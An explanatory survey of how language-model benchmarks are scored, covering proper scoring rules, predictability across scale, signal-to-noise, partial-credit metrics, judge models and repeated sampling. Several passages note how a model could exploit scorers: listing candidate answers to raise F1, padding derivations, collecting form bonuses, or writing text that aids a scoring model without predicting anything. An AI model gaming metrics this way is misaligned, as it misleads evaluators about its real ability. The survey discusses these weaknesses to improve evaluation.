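The Brier score and the number of bits are both best at the honest 70%. Raw probability keeps improving up to 100%, so it favours a model that forecasts 100%. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, give this as the reason not to evaluate language models by the raw probability of the observed text. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. Any forecast above 50% for A gets 70 questions right, so exaggerating doesn't raise accuracy, but an honest 70% and an overconfident 99% get the same score.

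Bits per byte is still strictly proper if the scorer divides the total number of bits by the total number of bytes. If the scorer instead averages the ratios of individual items, short answers count for more. For example, when a four-byte answer and an eight-byte answer are equally likely to be correct, a model gets the best average by giving the shorter one a probability of 67%. This distortion matters little when models differ only in size or training data, but it would matter if developers trained models on the averaged ratio.

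Being proper is a guarantee about honesty, and it doesn't imply that a score changes steadily as models grow.

### The step where predictability falls

Benchmark accuracy often lacks the smooth trend of pre-training loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines where in the calculation that regularity disappears. The tests covered five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), with models of up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They used models of several sizes from some families and checkpoints from one training run for others.

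The calculation has four stages:

log-likelihood of the correct option → raw probability → restricted probability → Brier score or accuracy

At each stage, the researchers correlated each item's score with training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train each model. If an item's correlation is close to 1, its score improves almost every time compute increases.

On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by log-likelihood. Converting log-likelihood to raw probability did not change rank correlations, because it keeps the models in the same order. Restricting the probabilities to the listed options cut the share of items above 0.75 to about 40%. The Brier score generally lowered correlations slightly further, and accuracy lowered them more. The same order of measures, from log-likelihood down to accuracy, appeared in at least 82% of the combinations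 of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

The first large loss of predictability therefore occurs in a continuous step. Restricted probability is one smooth quantity divided by another, with no threshold, yet it follows compute far less closely than raw probability does. The Brier score flattened the reported jumps in the 2023 emergence experiments, but a maintainer who replaces accuracy with it will still have this loss. So a measure can make a curve look smooth without making individual items easier to predict.

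The cause is the probability of the wrong options. Raw probability uses only the probability the model assigns to the correct text, while the later measures also depend on the probabilities of a few specific wrong options. In the Australian example, the raw probability of Canberra rises from 0.24 to 0.30 between the second and third checkpoints, but its restricted probability falls because the probability of Sydney rises even more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together as compute grows. However, for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

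Averaging over a benchmark doesn't remove this effect. If a model shifts 5 percentage points of probability from Melbourne to Sydney, accuracy changes only if the shift lifts Sydney above Canberra. An equal shift in the opposite direction on another item may not affect accuracy, so the two don't always cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every item, but leave open whether such forecasts would be accurate enough.

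Accuracy's poor result is partly due to how rank correlation handles right-or-wrong scores. With eight models in order of compute, an item that turns from wrong to right once and stays right has a rank correlation of at most 0.87. If only the largest model solves it, the correlation is 0.58, even though no model does worse on the item than a smaller one. This effect doesn't explain the drop from raw to restricted probability, since both can take any value between 0 and 1.

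The study also gives less direct evidence of predictability than a forecast would, because it correlated scores with compute across existing models and did not predict the score of a larger one. A measure could rise with compute but too irregularly to extrapolate, or dip in a pattern regular enough to predict. A high correlation is also not always desirable. If a model assigns more probability to Sydney as the capital of Australia as it grows, a measure that improves anyway fails to reflect a change that users would want to know about.

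### Signal, noise and decision accuracy

A developer who uses small models to choose between two collections of training text needs them to rank the collections correctly, even if they can't predict a large model's exact score. To test this, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. This produced 1,050 models and 300 pairs of collections to compare at each size.

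decision accuracy = number of pairs that the small and large models rank in the same order ÷ number of pairs

Ranking the collections by the average accuracy of models with 150 million parameters matched the order at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Eight methods that fitted curves to results from several model sizes did no better with the same amount of computation.

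Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used these models and others to ask which benchmarks give reliable decisions. They define two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score among models trained with similar compute) ÷ mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints ÷ mean score

Suppose 25 models score between 30% and 40%, with a mean of 35%, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points over its last checkpoints. The signal is 10 ÷ 35, the noise is 0.5 ÷ 35, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratio would be only 2, and the order of the models could easily depend on when training stopped. On a group of standard benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with it.

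Checkpoint scores can be used in place of repeated training runs, which take more compute. When the researchers trained 20 models with different seeds or data orders, benchmarks that varied a lot between runs also varied a lot between checkpoints.

They then rescored 30 benchmarks with bits per byte. The table compares bits per byte with each benchmark's original score, such as accuracy or the share of programs that pass their tests. Decision accuracy measures how well the ranking of models with 150 million parameters predicts the ranking at 1 billion. Scaling error is the relative error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score from models with up to about 1 billion parameters.

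| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, original → bits per byte | Decision accuracy, original → bits per byte | Scaling error, original → bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0% → 76.7% | 38.6% → 5.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 → 41.8 | 68.3% → 95.3% | 23.6% → 1.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 6.6 → 44.8 | 83.3% → 95.0% | 9.7% → 2.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 → 41.9 | 68.7% → 65.7% | 3.6% → 5.9% |
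| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7% → 61.7% | 7.6% → 27.8% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82.0% → 83.0% | 3.5% → 18.6% |

On GSM8K, choosing between these small models by the original score was no better than tossing a coin. The gap between the best and worst models was barely larger than one model's variation between checkpoints. Scoring with bits per byte instead made the benchmark usable for comparing them.

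Heineman and colleagues report that decision accuracy improved on 90% of the 30 benchmarks. That figure must include two ties, because their full table shows 25 improvements, two benchmarks with no change and three declines, on CommonsenseQA, PIQA and BIG-Bench Hard. On CommonsenseQA, decision accuracy fell even though the signal-to-noise ratio rose almost eightfold, so a higher ratio doesn't guarantee better decisions.

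They also report that the scaling error fell on 73.3% of benchmarks. The most striking exceptions, SQuAD and Jeopardy, both show that relative error exaggerates mistakes on quantities close to zero. In a separate set of forecasts for the same 13-billion-parameter model, the error for SQuAD was about 0.05 bits per byte, which is a 32% error only because the true value was about 0.15. The model's original score on SQuAD was about 87%, and near the top of the scale even a sizeable change in bits per byte hardly affects the score. Low accuracy on a hard benchmark also produces huge percentage errors because it is close to zero.

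### Which measure ranked the larger models?

The decision accuracy formula that Heineman and colleagues give applies the same measure to small and large models, so the 95.3% on MBPP compares how the two sizes rank on bits per byte. This shows that bits per byte is consistent across sizes, which is necessary for a good guide to accuracy but not sufficient. It almost certainly doesn't mean that bits per byte in small models predicts which large model writes more working programs, which would be the most useful result.

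The scaling errors have a similar limitation. To predict an original score, the researchers first predict the model's loss on the correct answers and then convert it to a score with an S-shaped curve. Predicting bits per byte requires only the first step. A smaller error there helps a developer who can use bits per byte directly, but someone who needs to know how many problems the model will solve still has to convert the loss to a score.

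*DataDecide* provides the more relevant test. In its main experiments, Magnusson and colleagues always rank the largest models by accuracy and change only the measure for the small ones. They tried several on ten multiple-choice benchmarks:

- the raw probability of the correct option
- the total raw probability of all the options, right and wrong
- the restricted probability of the correct option
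- the margin between the correct option and the most probable wrong one
- accuracy itself

On five of the ten benchmarks, the first two measures led to better decisions at small sizes than accuracy did. On the rest, the choice of measure made little difference. Restricted probability and the margin behaved much like accuracy, although both are continuous. This fits the finding of Schaeffer and colleagues that prediction becomes harder when a measure includes the wrong options. In these experiments, smooth measures helped only if they did not subtract or divide by the probability of wrong answers.

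The success of total probability is surprising because the measure doesn't distinguish Canberra from Sydney. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much text about a subject a model was trained on. A small model that gives city names a high probability was probably trained on more geography than one that doesn't, and a large model trained on the same text may learn which city is the capital. A high total probability is therefore a sign of useful training text but a poor guide to which facts the small model has learned. A developer who chose text only to raise total probability could end up with a model that writes fluently about geography but names the wrong capital.

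Raw probability loses its advantage as the models grow. In the last tenfold increase in compute before the target size, accuracy and similar measures tended to become better guides than the two raw probabilities, which sometimes became worse guides than before. A developer should therefore start with raw probability while accuracy is near chance, and switch to accuracy once the differences in accuracy between models exceed the variation between runs.

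The benefit is largest on two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. When small models were scored by accuracy, their results were almost useless for predicting how the large models would rank. Scoring the small models by the raw probability they gave the reference program predicted the order of about 80% of pairs correctly, even though the large models were still ranked by accuracy.

On GSM8K and Minerva MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, the same change did not help. Decisions stayed close to chance until the researchers also ranked the large models by probability, after which they were right for more than 80% of pairs. Heineman and colleagues' figures for these benchmarks, 76.7% and 90.0%, are much closer to the second result, which suggests that they too ranked the large models by a probability measure.

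The failure in mathematics may have occurred because probability is a poor guide to which models solve the problems, or because the largest models solve so few that their ranking by accuracy is mostly chance. The second explanation is quite likely, since models with 1 billion parameters are weak at mathematics, but only larger target models could settle it. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether changing the target can be justified. It can if the developer has separate evidence that probability correlates with solving problems in larger models.

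Question format also matters. *DataDecide* gives a model each question without its list of options and compares the probabilities of the answer texts. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with the usual multiple-choice format on models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Over the first 200 billion training tokens, MMLU scores in the usual format were mostly noise, while a sentence-completion version ranked the models by size throughout. The sentence-completion version also showed a clear benefit from training on scientific text that did not appear in scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language and common sense. The small models had learned some of the answers before they learned to pick one from a list.

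### When a likely reference answer misleads

Most items that need a written answer have more than one correct wording. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2. Model A gives a probability of 0.30 to "1/2" and 0.60 to "0.5", so it is right 90% of the time. Model B gives 0.50 to "1/2" and the rest to wrong numbers. Model A scores 0.58 bits per byte and model B scores 0.33, where lower is better, so the worse model gets the better score. A scorer could add up the probabilities of all the accepted forms if it had a complete list of them. Such a list is feasible for a fraction but not for a proof or a program.

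Likelihood can also be misleading for longer answers, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. To calculate the likelihood of a reference program, the scorer supplies the correct text up to each token and reads off the probability of the next one. If the model were writing the program itself, it would have to continue from any mistake it made. A high likelihood therefore shows that the model finds the reference solution plausible when given the correct preceding text, but not that it would have found any solution on its own.

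Bits per byte also weights every token equally, although some matter far more than others. In a 50-token program, a single token, such as a comparison sign, may decide whether the program works. Raising that token's probability from 10% to 60% saves 2.6 bits. Raising the other 49 from 95% to 99%, perhaps because the model has learned the usual indentation and variable names, saves 2.9 bits. Learning the style of the reference program therefore improves the measure slightly more than learning the correct comparison sign.

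Scoring with probabilities is also harder for models that reason before they answer. The relevant probability is that of the model reaching 49 through its own reasoning, but computing it would require averaging over all the reasoning the model might produce. The probability of 49 directly after the question measures only a snap guess, and its probability after a reference solution measures only whether the model can copy out a result. For these models, sampling complete answers is usually the only practical way to estimate the chance of success.

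Probability measures suit comparisons between closely related models, such as small models trained on different text. They work less well for comparing finished products from different companies, because those models may differ in style, format and how much they reason.

### Estimating a Brier score from samples

Many commercial models return only text and hide the probabilities behind it. Evaluators then can't calculate bits per byte, but they can still estimate a Brier score. Shao and colleagues needed a method for this because their own model generates several tokens at once from a list of numbers and never computes a probability for each token. Their estimate requires only two independent samples and the reference answer. Written as a squared distance, so that lower is better, it is:

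estimated Brier score = 1 + [the samples match each other] − [sample 1 is correct] − [sample 2 is correct]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Shao and colleagues use the opposite sign, so higher is better in their paper. The formula works because the chance that two samples match equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible answers. That sum is the part of the Brier score that seems to require the full list of probabilities.

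A pair of answers scores 0 if one or both are correct, 1 if they are two different wrong answers, and 2 if they are the same wrong answer. A single pair is therefore a very noisy estimate, but the average over many pairs is correct. If the model samples the four cities with the restricted probabilities from the first checkpoint, the average comes to 0.62, as before.

With more than two samples, an evaluator can use every possible pair:

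estimated Brier score = 1 + share of pairs that match − 2 × share of samples that are correct

Suppose two models each answer an item 16 times and are right eight times. The first gives the same wrong answer in the other eight runs, and the second gives eight different ones. Their accuracies are equal, but their estimated Brier scores are 0.47 and 0.23. Lower is better, and the second model scores lower because its wrong answers are spread out, which indicates uncertainty. A user who took the most frequent answer would be right with the second model and would face a tie with the first.

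Evaluators can apply the method to final answers after extracting and normalising them, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as a match. This also works for reasoning models, because each sample includes whatever reasoning the model generated.

Shao and colleagues tested the estimate on sequences of one to four tokens and combined the four results into a single score. Across models and checkpoints, that score had a correlation of −0.97 with the usual loss, which is close to perfect agreement because higher scores go with lower losses. The method doesn't work on long texts because two sampled essays practically never match each other or the reference, so nearly every pair scores 1 for every model. It also needs many samples to detect very rare successes, whereas a single calculation gives a stored probability of 0.001%.

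### Borrowing another model's probabilities

An evaluator can also have a model whose probabilities are hidden write text, and use an open model to calculate the probabilities. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) builds a benchmark this way from 1,363 equations in 138 recent physics and mathematics papers. The tested model is given the preceding text and the first part of an equation, and writes a forecast of the rest. A separate open-weight model then reads the forecast, and the benchmark records the probability it assigns to the equation's actual ending. As a control, the same scorer reads a similar amount of the paper's preceding text instead of the forecast.

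The method gives some credit to equivalent wordings. In one of Ranard's small examples, the paper's expression was X + A + B. Its log-likelihood per token was −0.01 when the forecast was identical, −0.71 when the forecast was X + B + A, and −3.31 without a forecast. The reordered version loses points where it departs from the paper, but the scorer can still use it to predict which symbols will appear.

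A few very improbable tokens can dominate an average log-likelihood. When a forecast has matched the paper closely so far, the scorer assigns high probability to the forecast's next tokens, so a harmless difference in notation gets a large penalty. Ranard therefore caps the loss on each token by raising any log-likelihood below −2 to −2. A token with a probability of 13% then scores almost the same as one with a probability of 0.001%. The capped score has no jumps, but it is flat below −2 and no longer strictly proper.

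All the tested models beat the control. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, the average gain per token was 0.201 for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, 0.184 for Claude Opus 4.7 at medium effort and 0.108 for GPT-5.4 nano at high effort. Within each model, more reasoning gave a larger gain. Scoring with Kimi K2.6, a much larger model from another company, gave the same order. Without the limit on losses, however, GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts did worse than the control.

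A model could also raise its score by writing text that helps the scorer without predicting anything. To check for this, Ranard fine-tuned the scorer to make better use of the preceding text alone and tested it on papers it had not seen. GPT-5.5's forecasts still beat this stronger control, but GPT-5.4 nano's did not. The check doesn't cover a model trained to exploit the scorer, so the benchmark would need further testing before being used as a training reward.

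Even then, the score measures how well a model predicts a paper's wording and notation, not whether it can derive a correct equation. The score is also unreliable for single equations. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher average at high effort than at medium effort, but with the Qwen scorer, high effort did better on only 39% of the equations. Ranard therefore uses the benchmark to compare averages over many equations, not to decide which of two forecasts is better.

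## Giving partial credit to finished answers

Evaluators who have only a model's text can still give partial credit by measuring how much of the answer is right. Every such measure also gives some credit to outputs that nobody could use. Maintainers can see how much by scoring deliberately useless outputs, such as the same answer to every item, as a baseline. They can also show people a few hundred outputs with intermediate scores and record which ones they could use. If outputs that score 0.8 are usable no more often than those that score 0.5, the higher score doesn't reflect greater usefulness.

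### Counting shared words

Token F1 compares the words in an output with those in the reference answer. (The "tokens" here are usually whole words.) It combines precision, the share of the output's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the output:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the output + words in the reference)

If the reference is "Denver Broncos", F1 gives the output "Denver Broncos won" a score of 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8, while exact match gives it 0. The output would satisfy anyone who asked which team won, so F1 is closer to the answer's real value. But F1 gives "not guilty" 0.67 against a reference of "guilty", although it means the opposite. F1 also ignores word order, so "the man bit the dog" gets a perfect score against "the dog bit the man".

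A model can also raise its F1 by listing several candidate answers. Suppose it rates Canberra and Sydney as equally likely. Picking one at random scores 0.5 on average, but writing "Canberra Sydney" scores 0.67 every time. With four equally likely candidates, listing them all scores 0.4, compared with 0.25 for a guess. Human readers would quickly notice that a list of candidates doesn't answer the question. Exact match is safer for verdicts and yes-or-no questions.

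### Edit distance for numbers and formulas

Evaluators commonly convert edit distance, the number of edits needed to reach the reference answer, into a score:

similarity = 1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer text

If the correct answer is 52318, then 52319, 92318 and 5318 are each one edit away and score 0.8. Comparing digits position by position would give 5318 credit for only its first digit, because the missing 2 shifts the digits after it. Edit distance therefore suits copying tasks, where dropping a digit is a common mistake. Like the share of correct digits, it ignores the size of a numerical error. If the score should reflect how much work it takes to correct an answer, the maintainer can time people making the corrections.

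Formulas need a different way of giving partial credit, because two correct formulas can look quite different. *PHYBench* (2025), a physics benchmark, turns each formula into a tree of numbers, variables and operations. It then counts the edits needed to turn the answer's tree into the correct one, and divides by the size of the correct tree. It also reduces the penalty when a whole component is missing but the rest is right, since each term in a physical formula may represent a separate effect.

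Even this measure can give no credit to a correct answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks. In one PHYBench problem, the reference answer for the tension in a rope was √6P/18. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal, and scored 0.

Ansari and colleagues then rescored 100 PHYBench problems with a judge model after removing 13 flawed ones. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last of three models, with 26.5%, to first, with 90.2%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (89.9%) and Fable 5 (87.6%). The new order is not reliable, because the auditors reviewed only problems that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every attempt of a separate run, so removing the flawed ones probably helped it more than the others. Still, all three scores rose enough to show that the original scorer had missed many correct answers.

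To prevent such failures, *CMPhysBench* (2025) standardises formulas before measuring the distance between them. Its scorer also converts units, accepts rounding within a tolerance, and handles intervals, matrices and inequalities.

### Why one missing match gives a BLEU score of zero

The translation metric BLEU combines four shares:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that match the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. The length penalty is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. Because the formula multiplies the shares, a sentence with no matching four-word sequence scores 0 whatever the other three shares are.

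Smoothing replaces the zero with a small positive number. One method adds 1 to the top and bottom of p₂, p₃ and p₄. The table applies it to two outputs, with "the meeting starts at nine tomorrow" as the reference:

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU | Smoothed BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the meeting begins at nine tomorrow | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0/3 | 0 | 0.49 |
| the meeting starts at nine today | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

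Smoothing removes the zero score, but the sentence with the wrong day still scores higher than the one with a harmless synonym. The smoothed score depends on the method. Replacing the zero count with 0.1 gives the first sentence 0.25 instead of 0.49, so scores from different smoothing methods aren't comparable.

BLEU was designed for whole test sets. Adding up the matches over thousands of sentences before calculating the shares makes a zero very unlikely. A maintainer who uses BLEU on single sentences should check it against human ratings of single sentences, because a metric can agree with human ratings on system averages and still disagree on individual sentences.

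### Numerical tolerance

A tolerance gives full credit to any number close enough to the reference answer. The rule in *Physics-R1* (2026) accepts errors of up to 1%. If the reference answer is 100, 101 passes and 101.1 fails, so the tolerance moves the threshold without removing it.

Arabov (2026), in *RusFinChain*, a Russian-language benchmark of financial calculations, uses both a threshold and a smooth alternative. The threshold accepts final answers within 5% of the reference. The smooth score falls along a bell curve as the relative error δ grows:

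score = e^(−δ² ÷ (2σ²))

With σ set to 0.05 for final answers, an error of 4.9% scores 0.62 and an error of 5.1% scores 0.59. The threshold gives these errors scores of 1 and 0. An error of 10% scores 0.14 with the same σ.

The 5% tolerance comes from auditing, where smaller deviations often count as immaterial, but it doesn't suit every item in the benchmark. One question asks for the real return on an investment that earns 12.33% while inflation is 4.55%. The correct method gives 7.44%. A model that subtracted the two rates got 7.78%, which is within 5% of the reference even though the method is wrong. In another item, a model calculated a tax bill of 25,705 roubles instead of 25,805.26. The error is 0.4%, but the taxpayer would still owe the difference.

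Arabov lists both answers as failures although both are within the stated tolerance, so either the scorer is stricter than described or the table is wrong. A wide tolerance can also hide errors in the reference answers. The paper's worked example gives 58,123.45 roubles as the value of a deposit, but its formula gives 58,011.08.

Extra points for form are easy to exploit. *Physics-R1* adds 0.1 for putting something in the answer box, 0.15 for recognisable units and 0.2 for a readable fraction anywhere in the solution, so a wrong answer can score 0.45. The total is capped at 1, which a correct answer already reaches, so the bonuses affect almost only wrong answers.

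### Does a softer score predict success better?

Arabov also scored the steps that lead to each answer. Eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters produced 8,100 responses. The hard version of the step score pairs each step with one in the reference solution and accepts numbers within 15%. The fuzzy version replaces that tolerance with the bell curve, at σ = 0.15, and gives each step credit for its best match. The soft version also uses the curve but spreads the credit over several possible matches. This table shows how closely each score tracked whether the final answer was right:

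| Score | Rank correlation with final-answer success |
|---|---|
| Soft F1 | 0.479 |
| Fuzzy F1 | 0.469 |
| Hard F1 | 0.385 |
| BERTScore (similarity of wording) | 0.331 |

The soft version has a setting that controls how widely it spreads credit. Arabov chose the value that gave the highest correlation with final-answer success in a pilot on 100 examples, so the 0.479 may be slightly too high. This tuning can't explain most of the gain, because fuzzy F1 doesn't have that setting and reached 0.469.

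A bigger problem is that the hard and soft versions differ in strictness as well as smoothness. If the last step is 10% off, it gets full numerical credit under the hard version's 15% tolerance and 0.80 under the soft version's bell curve, but the final answer fails its 5% tolerance. A hard score with a 5% tolerance might have predicted success just as well, but the paper doesn't test one. Other hard versions of the step score came close to the soft one, with correlations of up to 0.46. The comparison is also partly circular, since the last step usually contains the final answer.

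The result supports using step scores to diagnose errors, but not to replace the final check. Hard F1 averaged 0.65, while only 29% of final answers were right. The fuzzy and soft scores also give a step with no number a numerical score of 0.5, but give less to a number that is more than about 18% off, so a model can score higher by leaving out an uncertain figure. Arabov had not yet compared the scores with experts' judgements, though a pilot with three experts was under way.

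### Tests passed, parts answered and rubric points

The share of tests passed is the simplest graded score for a program. It would give 0.991 to the program described earlier that failed despite passing 99.1% of its test cases. But many tests check behaviour that already worked. Suppose a repair task has 100 tests, 90 of which pass before anyone touches the code. Doing nothing then scores 90%, and fixing half of the fault scores 95%. Subtracting the baseline gives a fairer figure:

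adjusted score = (share passed − share passed by doing nothing) ÷ (1 − share passed by doing nothing)

Half a repair now scores 50%, and doing nothing scores 0. But the tests may not be equally important. For example, a program that fails only on negative amounts may be useless to a bank. The maintainer can check whether the scores are reasonable by asking programmers how long each partial repair would take to finish.

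For answers with several parts, the equivalent is the share of parts within tolerance. *PhysMent* (2026) reports this share as a graded score alongside strict accuracy. GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5 by 50.0% to 45.2% on strict accuracy and by 0.583 to 0.351 on the graded score, so the gap grows from about 5 points to 23. Partial credit is not the only cause, because the strict score must ignore some of the parts that the graded score counts. If a strict pass required every part, GLM-5's graded score could not be lower than its strict accuracy. *PhysMent* explains that GLM-5 often gets the final value right but misses intermediate ones.

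A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and gives points for each element. In *PhysAlign* (2026), human experts award points for key formulas and conclusions in worked solutions, and the benchmark divides the total by the maximum for that problem. A benchmark score of 60% could mean that a model solved 60% of the problems completely and earned nothing on the rest, or that it earned 60% of the points on every problem. *PhysAlign* states that its score is average credit, not the share of problems solved.

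*PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level problems, scores the answer and the derivation separately. The answer score is strict, while the process score gives each step 1, 0.5 or 0, with 0.5 for a step that has the right idea but a local slip. Graders assess the model's own derivation instead of comparing it with the reference, which is fair to unusual solutions. But such a score can reward padding if it averages over the steps the model chose to write. A derivation with three correct steps and one wrong one averages 0.75, and splitting the correct part into nine smaller steps raises that to 0.90. A fixed list of required results prevents this but penalises unexpected routes. Before relying on rubric points, a maintainer should have two experts mark the same answers separately and check whether answers with more points are closer to a usable solution.

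### A pass mark of 80 against the raw scores

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compare a pass mark with the underlying grades. Models translated 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages and back into English. A judge model compared each result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The main score is the share of translations with at least 80 points. If a translation starts at 100, one critical error lowers it to 75, which fails, while four major errors lower it to 80, which passes.

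The two measures rank the 22 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96 calculated from the published averages. Gemini-3-Flash is first on both, the same six models fill the top six places, and the bottom three don't change. Skorobogat and colleagues say that models in the middle typically move by one or two places, but three move further:

| Model | Rank by share of passes | Rank by average raw score |
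|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (thinking) | 12 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 9 | 14 |

The chains through African and South American languages account for most of the swap in rank between DeepSeek and Qwen. DeepSeek passed on 7.2% of these translations and Qwen on 1.2%, while their average raw scores were 37 points apart, at 15.0 and −22.1. Someone who discards every translation below 80 would hardly notice the difference between the models, but an editor who repairs bad translations would. Both rankings use the same judge and the same deductions, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

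The researchers compared results from a simpler version of the test, which used one language at a time, with user ratings on LMArena. The rank correlation was 0.94, but it covers only six model configurations. With so few, 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent configurations.

In round-trip translation, a model that returned the English text unchanged at every stage would get a perfect score, and some early translation systems did copy text this way. A scorer therefore needs to check that each intermediate text is in the right language.

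### Do finer scales make better judges?

A judge model can grade on a scale of two points, five or a hundred. A finer scale produces fewer ties, but the extra grades help only if they track real differences in quality.

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) tested 25 judge models on 1,000 pairs of customer-service conversations. The researchers had instructed the agent to do better in one conversation of each pair, for example by being friendlier. Each judge scored every conversation separately from 0 to 1, and was right about a pair if it gave the better conversation the higher score. Judges that used more distinct scores tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.797.

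This doesn't show that a finer scale makes a judge more accurate. All the judges had the same instructions and the same scale, so the number of distinct scores was each model's own habit, and more capable models may both judge better and use more of the scale. The accuracy measure also counts every tie as an error, which automatically penalises judges with few distinct scores. The last column below shows how accuracy changes if a tie counts as half right, the average result of tossing a coin:

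| Judge | Distinct scores | Right | Tied | Right, with ties counting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 85.1% | 4.1% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 86 | 78.7% | 4.9% | 81.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78.7% | 11.6% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 | 68.1% | 27.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17 | 36.8% | 56.9% | 65.3% |

Gemma trails GPT-5.6-Sol by more than 10 points on the original measure but is slightly ahead on the adjusted one. It gives about a sixth as many distinct scores, which makes ties more likely. A developer choosing between two similar agents has good reason to dislike ties, but the gap on the original measure doesn't show that Gemma's judgement is much worse.

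A proper test would have the same judge score the same conversations on scales of different lengths, as Chang and colleagues recommend. It should use human preferences as the standard. In *PADMÉ*, the labels marking the better conversation matched the majority of three people on 85% of 104 checked pairs, so small differences between the top judges may reflect errors in the labels.

### Grading by comparison

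Judges often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one on its own. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, use this to grade writing in the style of 1831 to 1930, where many answers could be acceptable. For 346 of the benchmark's 866 questions, a judge model compares the new answer with genuine passages from the period and with several weaker answers. A Bradley–Terry model, similar to the rating system in chess, turns the results into strengths:

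probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and an advantage of 1 gives 73%. The strengths are reliable mainly for ranking. If every genuine passage beats every weak answer, the comparisons can't determine how far apart the two groups are. The researchers therefore held back some genuine passages, scored them as if a model had written them, and set the scale so that these passages averaged 0.90.

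Six people also compared pairs of answers. On writing tasks, the chance that a reader preferred the higher-scoring model's answer to a random question rose from 50% by 5 percentage points for every 10 points between the two models' scores. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-4o 26.0, so a reader would prefer GPT-5.6's answer roughly 73% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's score of 71.4 is indistinguishable from GPT-5.6's.

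Underwood and colleagues also checked whether the score depends on what it is supposed to measure. When they gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong historical settings, its score for writing tasks fell from 68.0 to 54.3. The drop is reassuring, but an answer for the wrong setting can still earn most of the points.

### Success rates over repeated samples

A benchmark can produce graded results by reporting a model's success rate on each item over repeated attempts. This rate estimates the expected score, so it measures reliability. No single answer receives partial credit, so a near miss still scores zero.

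Repeated attempts also allow a more generous measure, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts were right, the estimate is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 4 successes in 16 attempts and k = 4, the estimate is 73%, almost three times the 25% success rate.

The size of a model's lead can depend on whether scores are averaged over repeated attempts or count the questions solved at least once. On the physics questions that Ansari and colleagues retained from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.7% over four attempts and Fable 5 averaged 75.7%, a lead of 3 points. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four attempts and Fable 5 solved 83.6%, a lead of nearly 8 points.

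Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds rewards varied guessing. On a four-option question, four independent random guesses include the correct answer 68% of the time. The measure is appropriate when a reliable check, such as a proof checker or a complete set of tests, can pick out the correct attempt. Otherwise the user has to find the right answer among the four, and the average success rate is a better guide. A maintainer can validate either measure by running the whole process, including the selection of an answer, on real tasks.

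### Ability estimates from right-or-wrong items

Item response theory, which exam designers developed for human tests, estimates a test-taker's ability from the particular items they solve. Hofmann and colleagues apply it to language models with a standard two-parameter formula:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and an 88% chance if the discrimination is 2. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

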